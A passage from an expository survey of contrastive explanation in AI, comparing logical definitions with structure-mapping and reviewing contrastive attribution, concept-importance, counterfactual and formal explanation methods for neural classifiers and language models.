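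It also gives no basis for choosing between different reasons for the fact. Mahmood and colleagues prove that in a simple description logic, any minimal reason for Alice's success gives an explanation with no unmatched statements, because one can copy the reason and replace Alice's name with Bob's. An explanation that cites Alice's group and one that cites her funding would therefore tie.

Copying doesn't work when the question contrasts two classes, such as why Bob is a theorist rather than an AI expert. Each class has its own rules, and deciding whether there is an explanation below a given size is NP-complete. The article doesn't answer the question about Bob, but its definition allows a good answer: Bob publishes in mathematics, which is a theoretical topic and not an AI topic. This answer contains four statements, counting the rules for the two classes. An answer that explains why Bob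 is a theorist and merely adds that he is not an AI expert also contains four. Both answers have the same number of unmatched statements too, so neither measure ranks the informative one higher.

Mahmood and colleagues tested only contrasts between individuals, using 41 knowledge bases. An explanation took 0.4 seconds on average. They acknowledge that a user study is still needed to find out whether people prefer these explanations to ordinary ones.

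### How the definitions compare with structural alignment

None of these four articles cites structure-mapping theory, so any comparison with it is an inference. The main points are as follows:

| Approach | What corresponds | One-to-one? | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-mapping theory | Parts with the same role in matched relations | Required | Large, deeply connected systems of relations |
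| Miller | Values of the same variable | Automatic | As many variables as the conditions allow |
| Geibinger and colleagues | The same basic statement, true or false | Automatic | Short formulas, then a long common part |
| Koopmann and colleagues | Individuals that replace the same variable | Not required | A small difference, few conflicts or a large common part |
| Mahmood and colleagues | The two individuals or classes in the question | Not required | Similar reasons for fact and foil |

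The patterns in the interview example come closest to alignment. AIJ corresponds to AAAI because Alice published in AIJ and Bob at AAAI, just as two lintels correspond because other blocks hold them up. Changing only the name "Alice" to "Bob", as Mahmood and colleagues do, would match AIJ with itself. The explanation would then be that Bob had not published in AIJ, although a publication in any other journal would have sufficed.

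The missing statements resemble the Structure-Mapping Engine's candidate inferences. Alice's funding suggests that Bob has funding too, from an unknown source. The knowledge base doesn't support this, so the failed inference becomes part of the explanation, like the missing invitation from Oxford in Lewis's case.

In these patterns, a difference is always something that the fact has and the foil lacks, which makes it nonalignable. If the knowledge base recorded AAAI as a conference, a person could cite the alignable difference between a journal and a conference, but under the definition the difference would still be only that AAAI is not known to be a journal. Miller's pairs, such as four wings versus two, are alignable.

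Koopmann and colleagues don't require a one-to-one mapping, and they give an abstract example in which an explanation without conflicts has to map one individual to several. One could read the example as a club that admits anyone who recommends someone who recommends a fellow. Ann is a fellow and recommends herself. Ben is not a fellow and isn't allowed to recommend one. He could still get in by recommending a stranger who recommends Ann. In this explanation, Ann corresponds to Ben, to the stranger and to herself.

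Half of the one-to-one constraint is useful in their method. If two different individuals on the fact's side never share a counterpart on the foil's side, the statements about the foil alone can't contradict the rules. Changing names can break this condition. If Bob had recommended Alice for the job, replacing "Alice" with "Bob" would produce the statement that Bob recommended himself.

Systematicity has no direct equivalent in any of the definitions. The preference for a large common part is based on the number of shared statements, regardless of how they are connected. Facts such as "Alice published at AIJ" also contain no other statements, so there is no nesting to favour. Weitekamp and MacLellan (2026), in *SMTB*, argue that nesting is often an accident of notation. Their program for finding analogies rewards mappings in which many matches support one another, whether or not the statements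 are nested.

Weitekamp and MacLellan also show how strict matching can hide a difference. The equations 4x + 1 = 3² and 4x + 1 = 9 differ only on the right-hand side. The Structure-Mapping Engine matches the left-hand sides but can't match the whole equations, because the 3 and the 2 have no counterparts in the second equation, so it doesn't match 3² with 9. Their program allows the equations to match even when some parts have no counterparts, as does a pattern with a separate part for differences.

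The logical definitions need systematicity less, because the rules already determine what is relevant. Each statement about Alice has to be necessary for deriving her interview. A description of her hobbies could not be included, however detailed and richly connected it was, just as the radio should not be included in an explanation of why a car is smoking. But as with GeNME's near misses, if a rule is mistaken, the explanation will be mistaken too, even if it meets every condition.

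## Attributing a neural network's preference for one class over another

The logical definitions need rules that someone can write down, and a neural network has none. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Researchers usually explain this choice by attribution, which assigns each input feature or internal concept a share of the output. To make the explanation contrastive, they attribute the logit margin, which is the logit of the fact minus the logit of the foil.

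### From one logit to a margin

Attribution methods differ in how they measure a feature's contribution to a logit. Erasure removes the feature and records how much the logit falls. Gradient × input multiplies the feature's value by the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as the feature changes. Integrated gradients instead uses the average gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the logit and works backwards, dividing each unit's contribution among the units that feed into it.

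In a linear classifier, where each logit is a weighted sum of the features, all of these methods can give the same answer, the feature's weight times its value. The weights below are invented. The dog has all three attributes, each with a value of 1, so the weights are also the scores:

| Attribute | Beagle | Foxhound | Basset | Beagle minus foxhound | Beagle minus basset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
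| Drooping ears | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Under 15 inches tall | 2 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Legs in proportion to the body | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Logit or margin | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Attribution for the "beagle" score alone ranks the ears highest, although ears don't distinguish a beagle from a foxhound or a basset. If the margin between the beagle score and the other breed's score is attributed instead, the ears get zero, and the highest-ranked feature is height against a foxhound and legs against a basset.

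The subtraction also works in networks that aren't linear, as long as the attribution method itself is linear in the output it explains. Let A(z) be a feature's score for output z. For a linear method,

A(logit of fact − logit of foil) = A(logit of fact) − A(logit of foil)

With gradients, a feature's score for the margin between the fact and foil logits equals its score for the fact minus its score for the foil, because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. The same is true of erasure, because it only subtracts outputs. A feature that contributes equally to both logits therefore gets a contrastive score of zero. Methods that discard the sign of the gradient are an exception and have to start from the margin. If a feature has a gradient of 3 for the fact and −3 for the foil, the difference in size is zero, but the gradient of the margin is 6.

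In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Wang and Wang use linear classifiers to argue that single-class attribution is unsound for classification. Suppose a classifier distinguishes three dog breeds, and someone adds 10 to the weight of drooping ears for each breed. All three logits rise by 10, so the probabilities stay the same, but the ears' score for "beagle" rises from 3 to 13. The ears' scores for the differences between the breeds' logits do not change.

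*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. The method produced the same heatmap for "zebra" and "African elephant", covering both animals, while a contrastive version marked only the pixels of the animal in question. The paper also reports that contrastive heatmaps always differ between classes but don't always make sense. Subtraction guarantees that they differ, since swapping the fact and the foil reverses every sign.

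### Probabilities already contain a contrast

Many programs explain a class's probability instead of its logit, and the two are easy to confuse. A network usually turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials. If z(k) is the logit of class k and p(k) its probability, then

log p(fact) = z(fact) − log [sum over k of exp z(k)]

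Taking the gradient of both sides gives

gradient of log p(fact) = gradient of z(fact) − sum over k of p(k) × gradient of z(k)

The probabilities sum to 1, so the first term can go inside the sum:

gradient of log p(fact) = sum over k of p(k) × gradient of [z(fact) − z(k)]

An explanation of the log probability is thus a weighted sum of explanations of logit margins, one for each possible foil. The gradient of the probability itself is this sum multiplied by p(fact), so it ranks the features in the same order.

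For the invented dog, the probabilities are 0.936 for beagle, 0.047 for basset and 0.017 for foxhound. Height gets 0.017 × 4 = 0.07 and legs get 0.047 × 3 = 0.14. Both scores are small because the network is nearly certain, which leaves the foils a total weight of only 0.064. Wang and Wang divide by that total and call the result weighted contrast. They compare it with mean contrast, which weights all the foils equally, and max contrast, which uses only the strongest one:

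| Foil | Ears | Height | Legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxhound | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Strongest foil, here the basset (max contrast) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Both equally (mean contrast) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both, by probability (weighted contrast) | 0 | 1.08 | 2.19 |

Height ranks first under mean contrast, but legs rank first under weighted contrast. So the choice of foil has the same effect as it did with the mixture of horses and tigers, except that the mixture now depends on the image instead of the collection. Two heatmaps for "beagle" can differ because the dogs look different or because the network's second choice was a basset for one image and a foxhound for the other.

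Wang and Wang illustrate weighted contrast with a photograph of a black-footed albatross. The network gave that species a probability of 0.221 and the northern fulmar 0.731. GradCAM, a popular heatmap method, highlighted most of the bird for both species. Blurring the regions that GradCAM scored against "albatross" should have raised the probability of "albatross", but it fell to 0.013. When they blurred the regions that the contrastive version scored against "albatross", the probability rose to 0.835.

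They then tested this on whole collections. They took images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1, kept the regions that favoured one of the top two classes, and blurred the rest. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test with their own code and made sure that both methods altered the same number of pixels. The table shows the favoured class's share of the two classes' combined probability, for photographs of birds and GradCAM heatmaps:

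| Study | Favoured class | Original image | Ordinary heatmap | Contrastive heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | Most probable | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 |
| | Second | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Most probable | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| | Second | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

The studies agree closely, but the test favours contrastive heatmaps. The share it measures depends only on the margin between the top two classes, and when two classes dominate, weighted contrast explains little besides that margin. The test therefore confirms that the heatmaps correctly identify what moves the margin, but not that they are the better explanation for every purpose.

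Eriksson and colleagues also confirmed that changing pixels according to the ordinary gradient mostly raises the class's logit, while using the weighted gradient raises its probability and the network's accuracy. To do so, they had to correct an equation and learn from Wang and Wang that the pixel changes had been three times as large as reported. They could not reproduce the heatmaps' appearance. Wang and Wang had described the ordinary heatmaps as mostly positive, but in the reproduction they were mostly negative. Wang and Wang did not report how they drew the heatmaps, so their appearance may not be a reliable basis for judging either method.

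### The contrastive direction in text classifiers

An earlier method removes the shared evidence from inside the network. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, start from the last internal representation of a text, a list of numbers h. The network multiplies h by a list of weights for each class to get the logits, so the margin is d · h, where d is the fact's weights minus the foil's. Any part of h at right angles to d adds the same amount to both logits. Jacovi and colleagues discard those parts by projecting h onto d:

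projection of h = [(d · h) / (d · d)] × d

The projection is always a multiple of d, and only d · h varies from text to text, so the projection contains exactly as much information as the logit margin.

To find out what the margin depends on, they remove something from the text or from h and record the change in

p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)] = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

The projection preserves the margin, so it doesn't change this measure. Their results are contrastive because they measure the fact against one foil at a time.

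The foil made a large difference in one of their tests. The task was to classify whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a second. Networks trained for this tend to predict "entails" when all the main words of the second sentence also appear in the first. Removing information about this overlap changed the measure by 0.433 for the preference for "entails" over "neutral", but by only 0.006 for "entails" over "contradicts", so the overlap mainly helped the network rule out "neutral".

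Jacovi and colleagues also studied a network that assigns biographies to 27 professions. In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys were men. When they removed information about gender from h, the measure for "paralegal" rather than "attorney" changed by 0.804, far more than for any other pair. Masking names and pronouns in the text had a smaller effect on the same pair, about 0.105. Both results suggest that the network used gender to separate two similar jobs, but the larger figure may be inflated. Because nearly all the paralegals in the data are women, removing everything in h that predicts gender probably also removes some of what distinguishes the jobs.

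Contrast doesn't always change an attribution. Eberle and colleagues found that ordinary and contrastive scores agreed almost perfectly (0.99, where 1 is perfect) in classifiers of positive and negative reviews, where there is only one possible foil. When the classes were five medical professions, the two kinds of scores matched the words that people had marked about equally well, differing by at most 0.06.

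People marked about eight words per biography without a foil and four with one. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only when there was no foil. Eberle and colleagues couldn't tell from their comparison whether the network's contrastive scores were also concentrated on fewer words, because they always took as many top-scoring words from the network as people had marked.

### Why one word and not another

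A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and most of the evidence for the right token also supports many others. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution tends to pick out the last word, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why the model chose "barking" over other such words. The important word is "dog" when the alternative is "crying", and "stop" when it is "walking".

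To test this more widely, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive scores generally ranked the decisive word higher than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage of contrastive scores tended to grow with the distance between the decisive word and the prediction, probably because most of the grammatical evidence that supports both candidate words comes from nearby words.

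They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had favoured, for a total of 4,000 guesses. Half the examples were ones where the model had been wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses:

| Explanation shown | All examples | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 |
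| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 |

Yin and Neubig report that contrastive explanations were significantly better than ordinary ones, but the gain was only about 1.5 percentage points. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful, the students did little better than chance.

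The vocabulary is too large for a separate explanation of every foil. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 foils by which context words separated them from a given target. Many of the groups made linguistic sense, so one foil can sometimes represent a whole group. For the target "he", one group consisted of female pronouns, and for "man", another consisted of non-human things such as "fruit", "ship" and "mouse".

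GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its inputs in these tests were short. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to newer open models with up to 8 billion parameters and to standard benchmarks, including one with prompts averaging more than 12,000 tokens. They asked why a model produced a wrong token rather than a right one. Four larger language models proposed the first wrong token in each failed answer, and people checked the proposals. Substituting the right token had to correct the rest of the answer, and the model had to favor the wrong token by a margin of more than 1, or odds of more than about 2.7 to 1.

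Only about a fifth of the 926 failures met these conditions. Many mistakes have no single token where the answer goes wrong, or have one that the model can't recover from, so a contrast between two tokens doesn't apply to them.

In one case that did qualify, a user had forbidden commas, but the smallest Qwen3 model wrote one where "and" would have been correct. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma, although it clearly did in a larger version of the model. Across instruction-following, agent and coding tasks, Tan and colleagues judged that in most cases, scores for the input tokens were enough to reveal what had gone wrong. Usually, the model had given too little weight to a relevant token.

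Scores for the input sometimes show strong evidence for both classes without explaining why the model preferred one. For those cases, Tan and colleagues traced how the scores pass between tokens from layer to layer. In one example, a model wrote "First" instead of an opening bracket. The trace showed that the bracket's influence overtook that of "First" at layer 16 but fell behind again in later layers.

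Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained. For example, a small model continued "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" with 0 instead of 1. Knowing which tokens influenced the digit doesn't help much, because the mistake was in how the model calculated the power. Tan and colleagues think explaining the mistake would require tracing individual neurons.

They also report that larger models chose the right token in most of the cases the smallest one got wrong, and that the scores in those cases shifted towards the right token. Part of that shift follows arithmetically, because the scores add up roughly to a margin that now favours the right token. The change in the instruction's contribution is more informative. The instruction didn't count against the wrong token in the smallest model, but it clearly did in the larger ones.

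### Attributing the margin to visual concepts

A single pixel in a photograph means little by itself, so a ranking of pixels is hard to turn into an answer such as "because of its legs". *Contrastive Concept Importance*, from July 2026, attributes the margin to concepts, patterns that a program extracts from the network's activity. The researchers used a network trained on ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, and extracted ten concepts for each class they studied.

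To find the concepts for "beagle", their program records the activity in the network's penultimate layer for many images or image crops. It then looks for ten directions, c₁ to c₁₀, that can approximately rebuild every recorded activity:

activity ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + s₁₀c₁₀

The strengths s and the entries of each direction can't be negative. Concepts can therefore only add to one another, which tends to make each one correspond to a recognisable part or texture. For a new image, the program keeps the directions fixed and finds the strengths that fit best.

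It then applies integrated gradients to the margin, starting from an image with no concepts at all:

score of concept i = sᵢ × average gradient of the margin with respect to sᵢ

The average is taken along the straight path from zero to the image's actual concept strengths. If only a linear layer follows the concepts, the gradient is constant and the score becomes sᵢ × (cᵢ · d), where d is the same difference in class weights that Jacovi and colleagues used. A concept then scores highly if it is strong in the image and points in the direction that separates the two classes.

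Since integrated gradients is linear, each score equals the concept's contribution to the logit of the fact minus its contribution to the logit of the foil. Two concepts can therefore have the same score while differing in how much they support the fact and suppress the foil. One might add 5.0 to "beagle" and 4.5 to "foxhound", while another adds 0.3 to "beagle" and subtracts 0.2 from "foxhound". Both score 0.5, but the first is mostly evidence for a hound of some kind.

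The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, apparently because several important beagle concepts also strongly supported "foxhound", so their effects largely cancelled. Concept 9 was important for "beagle" in general but contributed much less to this contrast. Concept 2 even favoured the foxhound, although the program had extracted it from images for "beagle". The network confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often. In that contrast, more of the same concepts favoured the beagle, and several barely supported the ridgeback or slightly suppressed it.

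Wang and Wang's objection to single logits applies to this split, though not to the total. Suppose every class's weights change so that the second concept above adds 1 more to every logit. The probabilities stay the same, and the concept still scores 0.5. But it now adds 1.3 to "beagle" and 0.8 to "foxhound", so a concept that used to lower the foil's logit now counts as evidence for both classes. The split is meaningful only relative to some zero point, such as the average logit over all classes.

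### How much the concept scores add

To test the rankings, the researchers deleted the two top-ranked concepts from the network's activity for each of 202 pairs of classes and measured how far the margin moved in the predicted direction. Deleting concepts with high contrastive scores moved the margin more than deleting random ones. Contrastive scores also improved on ordinary concept importance, mainly because of concepts that support the foil.

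This limit on the gain is understandable, because a concept that strongly supports "beagle" often also favours a beagle over some other class, so an ordinary ranking finds many of the same concepts. However, it is not designed to find concepts that favour the foil. The ordinary ranking in this test also used a measure that is never negative, so it could not distinguish support from opposition. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using signed scores, and a comparison with signed scores for the "beagle" logit would show how much the foil contributes.

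The researchers also tested whether the top concepts are specific to a pair of classes. They deleted two of these concepts and compared the change in the margin between the two classes with the change in a broader contrast, such as dogs against everything else. For beagles and foxhounds, the deletion also considerably affected the broader contrast, so even the concepts that best separate these breeds are partly evidence that the animal is a dog. The effect was more specific to the pair when the foil was a less closely related class. This pattern generally held across 12 starting classes.

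The method extracts its concepts from only one of the two classes. If foxhounds had a feature that beagles never show, the beagle concepts might not include it, and its absence could not appear in the explanation. Explaining why a dog is a foxhound rather than a beagle would normally use the foxhound concepts, so the two explanations may not be exact opposites. The researchers propose a shared set of concepts for all classes as future work. The ten concepts also only approximate the network's activity, so the researchers advise relying on the order and sign of the scores more than on their exact size. All the results come from one network, and nobody tested whether the scores help people understand its decisions.

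### Why subtraction is the natural choice

All the methods above subtract, but one could combine two scores in other ways, for instance by taking their ratio. Yin and colleagues, whose argumentation networks link attributes to the classes they support or oppose, prove that subtraction is the only rule that meets three conditions. Suppose a node has influence a on the fact and b on the foil:

- Calibration: if b is zero, the contrastive score is a.
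- Antisymmetry: swapping the fact and the foil reverses the sign.
- Additivity: the score for P against Q equals the score for P against R plus the score for R against Q.

The proof uses an extra node with no connections, so nothing influences it. By calibration, the score for the fact against this node is a. By calibration and antisymmetry, the score for the node against the foil is −b. By additivity, the score for the fact against the foil is therefore a − b.

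The result doesn't determine how to measure a and b. Yin and colleagues consider the effect of removing a node, the effect of slightly changing its initial score, and its Shapley value, which averages the node's effect over every order in which one could add the nodes. Removal is useful for finding out what would happen without an attribute, and small changes are useful for finding out how stable a decision is. Shapley values account for the whole difference between two classes, after a correction for the classes' effects on each other.

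In a simplified medical example, a program scores an antiviral drug higher than an antibiotic. Asthma counts against both treatments about equally, so its contrastive score is close to zero. A raised white blood cell count has little effect on the antiviral's score but strongly supports the antibiotic, so it is the symptom that counts most against choosing the antiviral over the antibiotic. An explanation of the antiviral's score alone would give this symptom little weight.

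The foil can also expose a bias. Yin and colleagues took defendants' records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and deliberately made the labels unfair by moving about 70% of the African-American defendants labelled low risk to medium, and about 70% of those labelled medium to high. They then trained a neural network on the altered labels and rewrote it as an argumentation network. For one African-American defendant whom the program rated as medium risk, race had the smallest influence of the eight inputs on "medium" (−0.0175) but the largest on "medium rather than low" (0.2764).

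A likely reason is that "medium" is the middle category. The altered labels moved some African-American defendants into it and others out, so the effects on "medium" could cancel while the effect on "medium rather than low" remained. Among 141 defendants whose rating fell from medium to low when only their race was changed, the average rank of race rose from 5.16 to 2.62. Yin and colleagues selected these defendants because race made the difference between those two categories, so the result shows that a well-chosen foil can reveal a known bias, but someone looking for an unknown bias would first have to find the right foil.

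### What a ranking of features leaves out

A contrastive score ranks features but doesn't describe how the fact and the foil differ. For Miller's arthropods, attribution might give "legs" the highest score for "spider rather than beetle", but the user would still have to find out that a spider has eight legs and a beetle has six. In terms of structural alignment, the score identifies where an alignable difference lies without giving both of its values.

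The scores also don't show which parts correspond, so they can miss a difference in position. Schmid and colleagues' method can likewise miss the difference in position between the handles of teapots and vases.

Relations are the most serious omission. Suppose a network's margin for "arch" rises by 4 only when the uprights support the top block and stand apart. Erasing either feature lowers the margin by 4, so erasure gives each a score of 4, although together they contribute only 4. Shapley values give each a score of 2, which adds up to the correct total. A reader can't tell from either set of scores that the two features work only in combination, or which block supports which.

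The links between tokens in Tan and colleagues' traces show how influence passed through the network, not how the things in the text are related. A network could learn a concept that responds to one block resting on two others, and attribution could then give that relation a high score. But the relation would appear in the explanation as something like "concept 7", with a few sample crops, and a person would have to recognise it in them.

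## Explaining by the changes that would alter the class

A counterfactual explanation is an alternative to scoring features. It explains a program's decision by giving the smallest change to the object that would move it from the fact to the foil. Miller's answer to "why a bee rather than a fly?" can take this form, since changing the stinger and the wings together makes the program output "fly".

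The search looks for the object closest to the original that the program assigns to the foil. It can construct this object, whereas a near miss has to be a real one. The result depends on how the search measures closeness. For Miller's arthropods, it can count how many of the five attributes change. For molecules, *A Perspective on Explanations of Molecular Prediction Models* describes a distance based on the small fragments that each molecule contains. Of all the distinct fragments found in the two molecules, the distance is the fraction found in only one of them. For photographs, the search can add up the changes to the pixels, but two photographs can look identical even if every pixel differs slightly.

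### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) presented an early method of this kind for neural networks in *Explanations based on the Missing*. They borrowed the terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" from medicine and criminology. Suppose a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, and a doctor diagnoses flu. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives because their presence is enough to justify the diagnosis. Sputum and chills are pertinent negatives because the diagnosis depends on their absence; if the patient had also had them, the doctor would have suspected pneumonia.

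For a handwritten digit, the program looks for two small sets of pixels. The pertinent positive is a set of the digit's own pixels that the network would still classify the same way on a blank background. The pertinent negative is a set of blank pixels that would change the classification if filled in. In one example, where the network had recognised a 3, the pertinent positive still looked like a 3, and the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned the digit into a 5.

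To find the line, the program searches for the added ink that minimises

c × max(score of the fact − highest score of any other class, −κ) + size of the change + γ × reconstruction error

The first term falls as another class overtakes the fact, and stops falling once that class leads by κ. The second keeps the change faint and limited to a few pixels. The third uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild real digits. It rebuilds unnatural images badly, so this term discourages stray specks that no writer would produce. The constants c and γ weight the first and third terms.

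The formula uses the highest score of any other class rather than the score of a specified foil, so the foil is whichever class the search can reach with the smallest change. Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested the method on invoices that a network had rated as low, medium or high risk. For one medium-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on a list of forbidden parties. Being on the list would have made the risk high. This is a reasonable answer to "why medium rather than high?", but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know why the risk isn't low.

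Experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives and 90.3% of the pertinent positives for 45 such invoices. They accepted 88.2% and 86.6% of the features chosen by two attribution methods. In a sample this small, the differences between the pertinent positives and those features amount to only one or two invoices.

A pertinent negative can only be an addition. Adding stripes can turn a horse into a zebra, but turning a zebra into a horse means removing them, so the method has no pertinent negative for "why a zebra rather than a horse?". The stripes could appear among the pertinent positives, but the program selects those without reference to horses in particular.

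### Contrastive explanations without a foil

Formal explainability is a field that looks for explanations with logical guarantees, and its researchers use "contrastive explanation" in a different sense. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, give two standard definitions:

- An abductive explanation, or sufficient reason, is a minimal set of features that guarantees the class. Every object with the same values for these features gets the same class, whatever its other features are.
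- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that, if they are free to change, allow the object to get a different class.

"Minimal" means no smaller part of the set would be enough. A sufficient reason is stricter than a pertinent positive, which only has to produce the class on a blank background.

The definition has no foil, because a change to any other class counts. Cuartas Granada and colleagues point out that two outcomes are therefore always enough: the actual result and everything else. In Miller's table, changing any one of a bee's attributes makes the program output "unknown". "Bee" therefore has five contrastive explanations in the formal sense, each a single attribute. One of them is the number of legs, which is the same for bees and flies.

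Contrastive explanations and sufficient reasons determine each other. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* includes an example with three unnamed features, which one could read as a rule about loans. A program approves anyone who has no debts, and anyone who has both a job and savings. An applicant with no debts, a job and savings qualifies in both ways:

| Sufficient reasons for approval | Smallest changes that lead to refusal |
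|---|---|
| No debts | Acquire debts and lose the job |
| A job and savings | Acquire debts and lose the savings |

Each change has to break both sufficient reasons, because the program would still approve an applicant who met either one. The smallest changes are therefore the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every sufficient reason. Conversely, guaranteeing approval requires blocking both changes, either by keeping the applicant free of debt or by protecting both the job and the savings. Logicians call this relationship hitting-set duality. A program that has found every explanation of one kind can work out the other kind without consulting the classifier again.

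### Aiming the change at a chosen class

With three or more classes, the search must have a target in order to reach the foil. The same article gives the example of a disease with types 0, 1 and 2, where the patient diagnosed with type 2 has high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate.

To explain why the diagnosis is type 2 rather than type 0, the method merges types 1 and 2 into one class, "not type 0". The patient belongs to this class, and the method looks for the smallest changes that would take the patient out of it. Everything outside the merged class is type 0, so each of these changes is certain to reach the foil. The results differ from those for simply leaving type 2:

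| Goal | Smallest changes to the test results |
|---|---|
| Leave type 2 | Normal blood pressure |
| | Negative scan and low heart rate |
| Reach type 0 | Negative scan and low heart rate |
| | Negative scan and normal blood pressure |
| | Low heart rate and low or normal blood pressure |

Normal blood pressure alone would change the diagnosis only to type 1, and reaching type 0 takes two changes. Naming the foil makes the answer relevant, but in this example it doesn't shorten the list of possible answers.

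These guarantees require a program to translate the whole classifier into a logical formula first. The article's new algorithm did this within four hours for 492 of 554 test problems, compared with 166 for an earlier one. Those classifiers had at most 30 features, and a photograph has far too many pixels for this approach. They also had only two classes, so the tests don't show how well the method works when there are several possible foils.

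### Changing concepts instead of pixels

Even the smallest possible change to the pixels might not explain anything to a user. Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Choose your Data Wisely* that such a change could produce an adversarial example, an altered image that looks the same to a person but that the classifier puts in a different class. One remedy is to measure the size of a change by how much it alters the image's meaning.

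*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) applies the formal definitions to concepts such as "harbour". It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same mathematical space. Averaging CLIP's representations of several captions about harbours gives a direction for the concept. The researchers also learn a translation between CLIP's space and the representations inside the classifier they want to explain. To erase a concept, their program adjusts an image's representation so that it points neither in the concept's direction nor against it.

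A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the class. For some photographs of ships, "harbour" was a sufficient reason by itself. For some, the classifier stopped labelling them "ship" when the program erased both "bay" and "countryside". These photographs resembled a bay and were unlike countryside, so a lack of resemblance can also count as evidence.

Proving that a set of concepts is sufficient would normally require testing every combination of the others, which is impossible with a vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the classifier away from its original answer. If so, one test with all the other concepts erased is enough, and a sufficient reason is no stricter than a pertinent positive. They support the assumption with experiments but don't prove it.

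This method has no foil either, since erasing "bay" and "countryside" could lead to any class except "ship". Schmid and colleagues do have a foil when they compare teapots with vases, but they alter neither image, so they don't test whether removing the spout would change the teapot's class to "vase". One could combine the two approaches by erasing or adding concepts until the classifier outputs "vase".

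### Replacing a part with its counterpart

In *Contrastive explanations for machine learning predictions in chemistry*, Lamens and Bajorath (2025) divide a molecule into a core, called the scaffold, and the groups attached to it, called substituents. Their program replaces substituents with others from the data, or replaces the scaffold with one of similar shape whose atom count differs by at most 15%. Because the new part goes where the old one was, the two parts correspond in structural alignment, and the difference between them is alignable.

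The program then calculates how far the replacement moves the prediction towards a named foil:

shift = p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)] before the change − the same ratio after it

Jacovi and colleagues used the same ratio for text classifiers. If the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the shift is 0.2, but the fact is still more probable than the foil. The method can therefore report a change that doesn't switch the classification to the foil.

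Lamens and Bajorath tested the method on compounds that block dopamine receptors. A compound counted as selective if it was at least 100 times as potent against one receptor as against another. To explain why a compound was non-selective rather than selective for the D2 receptor, they looked for the replacements with the largest shifts. The three best scaffolds all replaced one five-membered ring, imidazolidinone, with another, pyrroline, and had shifts of 0.32 to 0.34. Replacing a fluorine atom with chlorine had no effect.

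Pyrroline rings occur in 31% of the D2-selective compounds and 10% of the non-selective ones. The log-ratio formula gives them a weight of ln(0.31/0.10) = 1.13 in favour of "D2-selective". This is consistent with the result of the replacement, but the data contained only 29 D2-selective compounds, nine of which had the ring. As a check, the researchers shuffled the labels and retrained the classifier, and the shifts disappeared.

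Photographs don't come with a list of parts, so a program can easily exchange the wrong ones. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) explains why a bird belongs to one species rather than another by copying regions from a photograph of the other species until the classifier changes its answer. On one collection, an earlier method needed an average of 5.5 replacements, and only 8.3% of them exchanged the same part of the bird, such as a wing for a wing. A version that takes the meaning of the regions into account needed 3.9 replacements, though still only 35.3% of them exchanged the same part. On another collection, the average number of replacements rose slightly, from 6.3 to 6.6.

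*Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a later method that can copy regions from five photographs and selects the most relevant region from each. This gives a better choice of counterparts, but matching parts one at a time does not check the relations between them, so a beak and a wing from two different birds may not fit together.

### Matching two scene graphs

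A scene graph represents the objects in an image as nodes and the relations between them as labelled links, such as "supports". *Structure Your Data* (Dimitriou, Lymperaiou et al., 2024) bases counterfactual explanations on the edits that would turn one image's graph into another's. The graph edit distance is the lowest total cost of such edits, which can add, remove or relabel nodes and links.

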